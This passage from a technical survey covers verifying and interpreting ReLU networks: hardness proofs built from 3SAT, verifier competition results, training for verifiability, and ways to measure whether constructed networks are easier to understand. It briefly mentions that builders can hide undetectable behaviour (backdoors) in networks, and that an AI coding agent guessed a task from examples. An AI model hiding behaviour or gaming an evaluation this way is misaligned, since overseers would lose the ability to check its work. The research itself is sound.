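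A more ambitious approach is to map all the linear regions and check each one. Woods and colleagues mention a parallel algorithm that can do this for networks with thousands of neurons, but most modern networks are far larger. The difficulty is the number of regions, since the way they fit together is fairly simple. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of width and depth.

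A network with many regions can still be easy to verify for some properties. The ten-layer sawtooth has 1,024 pieces, but to prove that its output stays between 0 and 1 whenever its input does, we only need to show that each layer maps this interval into itself. Each layer has two cases, so the whole proof takes 20 small checks. The builder's account of the network makes it easier to find this intermediate claim.

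A verifier checks a claim about a network against its weights, so nobody has to trust the builder. Inspection can require more trust. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a builder can hide behaviour in a network where no efficient examination will find it. Knowing that a network was constructed is therefore reassuring only to people who can trust the record of how it was made.

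### Networks built from logic formulas

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

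*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in the proof that reachability is NP-complete. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any allowed input gives a particular kind of output. When that output is one we want to rule out, solving the problem is the same as verifying the network.

The proof turns logic formulas into networks. It uses a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT, in which a formula consists of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In Sälzer and Lange's simplest version, there is one hidden layer and the output is

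y = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − tⱼ).

The first sum runs over the variables, and two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The second sum runs over the clauses and uses one ReLU for each. The term tⱼ is the number of true conditions in clause j, computed by adding x for each plain variable and 1 − x for each negated one.

With inputs between 0 and 1, each variable contributes at most 1/2 to y, and reaches that maximum only when its input is exactly 0 or 1. Each false clause subtracts 1. So with n variables, y can reach n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

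One of their formulas has four variables and three clauses: "A or B", "not-A or B or not-C" and "not-B or C or D". The network has 11 ReLUs. Setting B and C to true and the others to false satisfies every clause and gives y = 2. Setting everything to false violates the first clause and gives y = 1. Setting every input to 1/2 gives y = 0.

The original proof went wrong in this last case. Katz and colleagues included a part meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it let through every value in between. The network could then give the target output for an input that didn't correspond to any choice of true and false. They fixed this in a later version of their paper.

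Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that the problem is in NP. The original argument used an input as the solution to check, but didn't show that the input could be short enough to write down. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing these leaves a set of linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. Verification is therefore fast for any fixed number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from having many of them.

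The problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when the weights and biases can take only three values, which are zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number. The first version of the proof also used hidden units without an activation function, but the extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that ReLUs alone are enough.

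These networks are about as decomposable as a network can be. Each unit belongs to one variable or one clause, and anyone with the formula can label every unit correctly. But even with the labels, we would have to solve the formula to find out whether y can reach n/2. Knowing the purpose of each unit therefore doesn't make these networks easier to prove things about.

A proof that verification is hard has to use constructed networks, because it must tie a network's answer to the answer of another hard problem. These networks are extreme cases, so the proof doesn't show that constructed networks are generally harder to verify than trained ones. It also gives little information about networks built from polygons or trees, or about typical trained networks.

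*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random changes to the weights are not enough to remove the difficulty, so it would not necessarily disappear if training moved them slightly. Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLUs for each clause and adds random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

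The proof relies on the fact that it is already NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. With m clauses, the network's highest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise grows more slowly with m than this margin does, so the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

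Soltanalian concludes that no exact verifier can be fast on average for every such network, assuming that no fast randomised algorithm solves NP-complete problems. The noise is much smaller than the changes that training often makes, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives the best picture of what current tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from eleven teams. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and solved 3,164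 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, came second.

For one set of problems, Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half the formulas have a solution. Manino knew the correct answers in advance, so the set can expose errors in a verifier, much as compiled transformers can expose errors in an interpretability method. The competition penalised three tools for wrong or invalid answers on this set.

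Four tools solved all 100 problems, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. Five others each proved unsatisfiability for at most one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, although four of them found solutions to nearly all the satisfiable ones. Proving that a formula has no solution requires ruling out every input, while a single input is enough to show that it has one. The best tools can now solve formulas of this size but may still fail on larger ones.

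A network's size alone doesn't predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the competition set for it, some of which allowed only a few pixels to change. The same verifier solved only 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller image classifiers, which Konstantin Kaulen had selected partly because they were hard to verify.

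Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in cost. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a program, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the function stays the same. We can do something similar to the XOR network by hand. For inputs that are never negative, we can replace its first unit, which outputs s, with

1 + max(0, s − 1) − max(0, 1 − s).

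This also equals s, but both new units are unstable in the square around (1, 0). The network now has three unstable units there instead of one, although its decision boundary hasn't moved. The computation needed to verify a network therefore depends on both its decision boundary and how the weights represent that boundary.

A proof can also apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. The difference can matter for inputs very close to the boundary. In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on a counterexample's input, because widening the permitted region could turn a true property into a false one. They still accepted counterexamples with rounding differences of up to 0.0001 in the output, but did not penalise a tool for claiming a proof that only such a counterexample contradicted.

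### Training a network to be easy to verify

Xiao and colleagues changed the training instead of the verifier. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tried to prove, for each test image, that changing the pixels by up to 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not change the predicted digit.

They began with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, and then added a penalty on the sizes of the weights. They set the smallest weights to zero, and removed ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off. Finally, they added a term to the loss that penalises unstable units. If the unit's input has lower bound l and upper bound u, the term is

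−tanh(1 + u·l).

For an unstable unit, l is negative and u is positive, so their product is negative and the penalty can rise towards 1. For a stable unit, the product is positive and the penalty falls towards −1. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by moving the whole range to one side of zero.

| Training method, each adding to the one above | Images proved safe | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
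|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.0% | 2,970 seconds | 99.17% |
| Penalty on weight sizes | 82.2% | 22.0 seconds | 99.00% |
| Smallest weights set to zero | 89.1% | 11.7 seconds | 98.99% |
| Little-used ReLUs removed | 91.6% | 6.4 seconds | 98.94% |
| Penalty on unstable units | 94.3% | 0.5 seconds | 98.68% |

The average solving time fell from about 50 minutes to half a second, while accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. The first row covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each, whereas the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes. Most of the improvement came from fewer nonzero weights, which also gave Gao and colleagues' transformers smaller circuits. Nobody assigned roles to the units in either case, so these results support the rival view that sparsity and constraints matter more than how the weights were produced.

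The penalty on unstable units can reduce accuracy by more than this. A digit network trained with a stronger penalty had only 16% as many unstable units as one trained without it and was 65 times faster to verify, but its accuracy was one percentage point lower. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could prove safe from 7.1% to 20.3%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%, so some of the unstable units had evidently helped the network classify images correctly.

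Those results are now eight years old. Kaulen's classifiers for the 2026 competition use a newer training method that includes interval bounds in the loss, so the network learns weights that make even these crude bounds fairly tight. The table compares the classifiers' results on CIFAR-10 with those of Xiao and colleagues. The networks, verifiers, computers and time limits all differ, so the table shows progress in the field as a whole and can't isolate the effect of any single change.

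| Largest change per pixel | Proved safe, 2018 | Proved safe, 2026 | Ordinary accuracy, 2018 | Ordinary accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 45.9% | 66.0% | 61.1% | 83.5% |
| 8/255 | 20.3% | 35.5% | 40.5% | 57.2% |

Some of these networks still take a long time to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test images across Kaulen's six networks. It timed out on 6.6% of images for the network in the first row of the table and 14.3% for a wider version, which had higher ordinary accuracy but a smaller share of images proved safe. Kaulen describes the computation needed for verification as a major obstacle to further progress in this kind of training.

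Another problem set in the competition comes closer to a controlled comparison because it uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and three training methods, two of which aim to make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues report only combined results for the three methods, so we can't tell how much those two helped.

The competition includes networks constructed from formulas and networks trained on images, but it doesn't pair a constructed network with a trained one that has the same task, size and accuracy, the comparison that would matter most here. Xiao and colleagues' penalty would also be easy to add when training starts from a prescribed boundary. It might keep the gates' lines away from regions that matter for a proof, but it wouldn't specifically preserve the gates' original roles.

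### Guarantees that hold throughout training

With some architectures, certain proofs take little computation whatever the trained weights are. The output of the monotone network described earlier never falls when an input rises, so its lowest output in any box is at the corner where every input is lowest. Evaluating the network once at that corner shows whether the output stays above a threshold throughout the box.

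Another kind of architecture limits how quickly the output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values. If a designer rescales each layer's weights so that they don't increase distances either, the whole network has L at most 1. Then, if the output at one input is 0.3 above the threshold, it stays above the threshold for every input less than 0.3 away from that one.

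Steep gates weaken the Lipschitz guarantee. A sigmoid gate with κ = 30 has a slope of 7.5 on its line. Near a corner of the square network, two gates can be this steep at once, which makes the Lipschitz constant L about 10.6. At the centre of the square, the total is 0.5 above the threshold, so the guarantee covers a radius of only 0.5/10.6, or about 0.05, although the boundary is 1 away. Doubling κ would make the prescribed square more accurate but halve the guaranteed radius.

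A ReLU network can also be forced to be linear on a chosen region. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) describes a method that guarantees this throughout training and needs only small changes to how the network computes its output.

Adjusting the biases is one way to get such a guarantee. Each first-layer unit's input is a linear function of position, so if the region is a polygon, the input's highest and lowest values there are at corners. If the input is positive at some corners and negative at others, shifting the unit's bias just far enough to give the input the same sign at every corner makes the unit stable on the whole polygon. Once every first-layer unit is stable, the inputs to the second layer are also linear on the polygon, so the same procedure works there and in every later layer. Repeating the shifts whenever the weights change maintains the guarantee throughout training.

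When the region is the square around (1, 0) in the XOR network, the second unit's input, s − 1, is −0.4 at one corner, 0 at two and 0.4 at the other. Lowering the bias by 0.4 changes the unit to max(0, s − 1.4), which is zero on the whole square. The output there is then s, which is at least 0.6, so checking the four corners proves that the modified network accepts every point in the square.

But this change also affects points outside the region. At (1, 1), where s = 2, the output rises from 0 to 0.8, and the network wrongly assigns that corner to class 1. Training could correct this by changing the second unit's output weight from −2 to −4, which lowers the output at (1, 1) to −0.4. The network would then classify all four XOR corners correctly again. The guarantee would still hold, but the accepted strip would run from s = 0.5 to s = 1.7 instead of ending at the prescribed 1.5.

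This procedure is practical only for regions with few corners. A triangle has three corners in a space of any dimension, but a box around an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. When the procedure is applied to several regions at once, if two share a pattern of active and inactive units, the network must also be linear on everything between them, because the set of inputs with any one pattern is convex. *mPOLICE* (2025) avoids this by giving each region its own pattern, so the network need not be linear between them.

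## How to measure whether a constructed network is easier to understand

A verifier can prove properties of a network that nobody understands, so neither solving time nor the number of unstable ReLUs measures how easy a network is to understand. Circuit-finding scores come closer, but they measure how well the search method works and require a network with a known circuit. Other measures could apply to both constructed and trained networks, but researchers have used them almost entirely on trained ones.

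### Distance, curvature and size of the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measure how far an image is from the decision boundary and how sharply the boundary bends. They first search for the smallest change to the image that makes the network misclassify it, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continue until they have 50 directions. They also try random directions between these to see whether the boundary stays close, and calculate the boundary's curvature at some of the points they found.

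Starting from the centre of the square network, this search would find the midpoints of two neighbouring edges, both at a distance of 1. The boundary at the corner between them is 1.36 from the centre. The edges are almost flat, but the curvature at the rounded corner is κ/(2√2), which is 10.6 when κ is 30 and 106 when κ is 300. The sharper gates make the square more accurate and its corners ten times as curved, so a highly curved boundary isn't necessarily harder to describe.

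Paiton and colleagues compared two architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. For example, a change of length 0.25 in the closest direction cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95.3% to 1.9%, but that of an adversarially trained network only from 90.8% to 79.9%. Anyone comparing constructed and trained networks should therefore use the same training method for both.

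The search fixes one direction at a time and can miss a closer part of the boundary, so its distances are upper bounds on the true distances. The curvature calculation needs smooth activation functions, which rules out step gates and ReLUs unless someone replaces them with smooth approximations.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the size of a network's decision boundary, which is a length in the plane and what they call a volume in higher dimensions. They sample random points and use a quick adversarial attack to estimate what fraction lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. In the XOR network, the two edges of the strip have a total length of √2 inside the unit square. With ε at 0.01, the band around them covers 2.83% of the square, and dividing this area by the band's width of 0.02 gives the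 length, 1.41.

On three sets of images, convolutional networks with less boundary were more accurate. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between tasks.

The attack measures distance by the largest change to any single input, which could bias a comparison with constructed networks. By this measure, a band around a diagonal line is √2 times as wide as one around a horizontal line. With 784 pixels, the band around one flat boundary can be up to 28 times as wide as the band around another. A network built from tests of single pixels could therefore seem to have far less boundary than a trained network with oblique hyperplanes, unless the researchers corrected for direction.

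Distance, curvature and volume depend only on the decision boundary, so they are useful for checking whether two networks have the same boundary, but they can't show which network's weights are easier to read.

### Explanations from linear regions

Linear regions depend on the hidden units as well as the boundary. Woods and colleagues use these regions to explain why a network chose a class for a particular input. Their algorithm lists the inequalities that define the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen class has the highest output, and then deletes every inequality that the others already imply.

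At the point (0.7, 0) in the XOR network, the sum of the inputs, s, is 0.7. The first unit is on and the second is off, so s is above 0 and at most 1. Class 1 also requires an output above 1/2, which here means that s is above 1/2. Together, these conditions give the explanation "class 1 because s is above 1/2 and at most 1". This is correct but misleading, because the upper limit only marks where the second unit turns on, and the class doesn't change until s reaches 3/2.

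The same procedure applied to the step-gate version gives "s is between 1/2 and 3/2", which describes the whole strip, so one explanation covers class 1. The ReLU version needs two. The number of explanations needed to cover a class, and the number of conditions in each, could therefore measure how directly the hidden units represent the boundary.

To explain why the network did not predict another class, Woods and colleagues search outward through neighbouring regions until they find one where the network predicts that class. Gaines and Bi prove that the shortest path between any two regions crosses at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. For one layer of 100 units the limit is 101, regardless of the number of inputs. For seven layers of 250 units it is about 6 × 10¹⁶, which is too large to be useful in practice.

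These methods can handle larger networks when they cover less of the input space. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues, 2025) maps every region of two classifiers, which have two inputs each and 12 and 15 hidden units. The most efficient parallel algorithms can handle thousands of units, but Gaines and Bi call an exact map intractable for most networks. For a much larger network, one can map a flat slice of the input space. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes the first provably exact method for this, which also finds points certain to be on the decision boundary. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), the method works even on industrial-scale networks, but typically on a two-dimensional slice, such as the plane through three training images. A slice like this can easily miss the part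 of a 784-dimensional space where a unit matters.

The arrangement of regions doesn't always reveal the boundary either. Bosca and colleagues drew a graph with a point for each region and a link between neighbours, then used a standard method to cut the graph in two. The cut put 19% of the regions that contained data on the wrong side in one network and 10% in the other. The cut matched the classes perfectly only after they gave more weight to regions with more training examples.

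### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it makes a property of the network easier to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write programs that take a network's weights and return a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy over all possible inputs. A good explanation should allow a program that needs little computation and gives a guarantee close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the amount of computation as a measure of the explanation's simplicity, and the closeness of the guarantee as a measure of its accuracy. Without an explanation, the program can return 0% immediately, or use a great deal of computation to run the network on every input and get the exact accuracy.

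Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The networks have one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. The cubic strategy, named for how its computation grows with the number of tokens, uses the fact that attention takes an average. It checks only simple sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that is right on the relevant simple sequences must also be right on their mixtures. The strategies that need less computation use more of the explanation to avoid checking even these simple sequences one by one.

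| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Below cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Below cubic, without a better way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows use the same explanation of the network, so the score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The weaker proof bounds two terms separately even though they share a variable, which lets that variable take two different values at once. Interval bounds failed on the square for the same reason.

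An exact construction could have a far shorter proof. In the trained networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44 on average. If a builder used exactly this factor everywhere, made the head copy perfectly, and kept all other contributions too small to matter, the network would always output the largest number. At most three positions can hold the same smaller number, so together they would get at most 3/3.44, or 87%, of the attention that the largest number gets. This single comparison would prove 100% accuracy on all 16.8 million sequences.

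Gross and colleagues did not test such a network. It would need about 64 dimensions to copy 64 different numbers exactly, while their trained networks have only 32, so its proof would be shorter partly because the network is larger.

### Small errors that add up

The trained networks need longer proofs because they follow the explanation only approximately. Gross and colleagues found that one component of the matrix that controls attention is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component barely changes the matrix. But the matrix is a product of several others, and simplifying each of those leaves a small unexplained error. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the estimated total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee trivial.

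The problem appears even when errors only add up. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total as large as 1. Across layers, one error can also multiply another. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network mostly cancel.

An exactly constructed network has no unexplained errors of this kind. Its gates may be imperfect, but the size of their error is known, such as e^(−κδ) for a sigmoid gate. Proof length is therefore the most direct measure of whether construction helps. A network can lack a short proof even when every weight is exact and every unit has a label, as with the networks built from 3SAT formulas.

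Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, come closest to comparing a constructed network with a trained one. They trained 100 networks from random starts to take two reorderings of five objects (there are 120 possible reorderings) and output the result of combining them. They then worked out an explanation of how the networks did this.

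Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of each trained network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run can check its accuracy on all 14,400 input pairs. The program then calculates how far the trained network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network favours the right answer by more than this difference, the trained network must also be right.

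This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The guaranteed accuracy averaged only 50.4%, but few networks were near that figure. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing useful for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same networks guaranteed 0% accuracy every time.

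Wu and colleagues' program never overstates a network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. Someone could therefore test whether a builder's notes are still accurate after training by running the program with the same notes on the original and trained networks and comparing the guarantees. In the square network, for example, the total is at least 3.99 wherever both coordinates are between −0.8 and 0.8, which is 0.49 above the threshold. If training has changed the total relative to the threshold by less than 0.49 throughout that box, the old notes are still enough to prove that the network accepts the whole box. A failed proof would be weaker evidence that the notes are wrong, because the estimate might be too pessimistic.

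Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to modular addition in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They explain a trained layer as estimating the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. This explanation let them put a useful limit on the layer's error without running every input. They also argue that Gromov did not establish that trained networks follow the formula, because the evidence showed only that each unit's weights are close to a single wave. This seems too harsh, since Gromov also found that the phases matched, but a proof would be stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights.

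The main practical obstacle is that a person has to write a proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, which represents a network's activity across many layers with one shared set of features. The guarantees from these proofs are useful for some single layers of a small language model but not for a whole model. For now, this measure works only for small networks and simple tasks.

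### Asking people

A short proof doesn't guarantee that a person will find a network easy to understand. Woods and colleagues point out that explanations need testing on real users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), is a good example of how to do this. In its experiments, a total of 3,800 participants saw models that predict apartment prices. The models gave the same predictions, but used either two or eight features, and either displayed or hid their internal calculations.

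People who saw the calculations of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's calculations were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A test of constructed networks should therefore measure separately how well people predict a network's output and how well they spot its errors.

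Researchers could show participants the square network's weights and ask them to predict the class of new points. In a second task, the researchers could move one gate's line so that the network wrongly rejects part of the square, then ask which unit is responsible. Someone who has only seen a picture of the boundary could do well on the first task but would have to guess on the second, because that task requires connecting the boundary with the weights.

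Half the participants should get notes on what each unit does. If constructed networks are easier to understand only when participants have these notes, the advantage comes from the documentation. An analyst might be able to write equally good notes for a trained network, in which case a fair comparison would include the time it took to write them.

Human tests are slow, and their results depend on how researchers display the network and whom they recruit. They are also practical only for small networks, since participants won't read 2,428 gates in an hour. Language-model agents could read more, but they might guess the task from examples, as Claude Code did, so researchers would have to withhold the network's inputs and outputs.

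### A matched experiment

None of these measures can settle the question if the networks differ in size, accuracy and boundary as well as in how they got their weights. An experiment with four networks of the same architecture could separate these effects:

- **Frozen:** a constructed network that nobody trains.
- **Further-trained:** the same network after gradient descent on a set of labelled examples.
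- **Data-trained:** a network trained on those examples from a random start.
- **Imitator:** a network trained from a random start to reproduce the frozen network's output at a very large number of points.

The imitator is the crucial addition because it should have almost the same boundary as the frozen network, but nobody has assigned roles to its units. Comparing the two would show whether the frozen network's weights are themselves easier to understand, apart from the boundary they produce.

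| Networks compared | Main difference | What it would mean if the first were much easier to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and imitator | How the weights represent the boundary | Construction makes the weights more readable |
| Imitator and data-trained | The boundary | A prescribed boundary helps, whatever the weights |
| Frozen and further-trained | Changes made by training | Training removes some of the benefit |
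| Further-trained and data-trained | The starting weights | Some of the benefit survives training |

If the rival view is right, the frozen network should be about as easy to read as an equally simple imitator. An ordinary imitator would probably be less simple, because constructed networks often have many zero weights. The experiment should therefore include a second imitator, trained with the same number of nonzero weights in each layer as the frozen network. If the ordinary imitator is harder to read than the frozen network but the sparse one is not, sparsity explains the advantage of construction. If both are harder to read despite having the same boundary, that is evidence against the rival view.

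A few hundred training examples with wide gaps between them would leave room for different boundaries. If the examples covered the plane densely and took their labels from the prescribed square, the data-trained network would learn nearly the same square as the imitator, so comparing them would be pointless. The frozen network should classify all the examples correctly, so that it starts with no disadvantage in accuracy. The three trained networks should use the same optimiser and number of steps, and the researchers should compare versions with similar accuracy on new points.

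It is also important to confirm that the imitator has the same boundary as the frozen network. In the plane, IoU on a fine grid is a good first check. A verifier can go further by proving a limit on how much two networks' outputs differ over a whole region. Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* for single layers of a language model and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. For one layer of GPT-2, training the simpler network to be easy to verify reduced the proven limit by about 90%. If the same method showed that the imitator's output is always within 0.05 of the frozen network's, the two networks could classify a point differently only where the frozen network's output is within 0.05 of the threshold.

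Readers shouldn't be able to guess which network was constructed. Weights such as −30 and 0 would reveal that the square network was, but rotating the square by an arbitrary angle would turn them into ordinary-looking numbers without changing any gate's role. The researchers should also shuffle the hidden units. If the constructed network is easier to read only before the rotation, its round numbers made it easier.

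Researchers should train many networks of each trained type, using different random seeds. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the guarantees were mostly near 0% or 100%, so a sample of three or four networks could have supported almost any conclusion. For the further-trained network, researchers can vary the order of the training examples between runs. The analysis should treat each network, not each reader's answer, as a separate case, because 50 people who read the same network provide evidence about only one network.

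*A comparative analysis of a neural network with calculated weights* (2025) is a partial precedent. It compares networks that recognise handwritten digits, some starting from calculated weights and some from random ones, using training sets of different sizes. The networks that started from calculated weights performed much better when the training set was small. But the paper compares only accuracy and training time. It doesn't include an imitator or test whether anyone could read the results.

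The square would be a good first task because a person can read all four of its gates, but success there might not carry over to larger networks. The largest-of-four task could come next, because Gross and colleagues have already written proof strategies for it. A builder could construct an exact version with 64 dimensions, and the researchers could train the other networks at the same width. They could then tell how much of the reduction in proof length comes from construction and how much from the extra dimensions.
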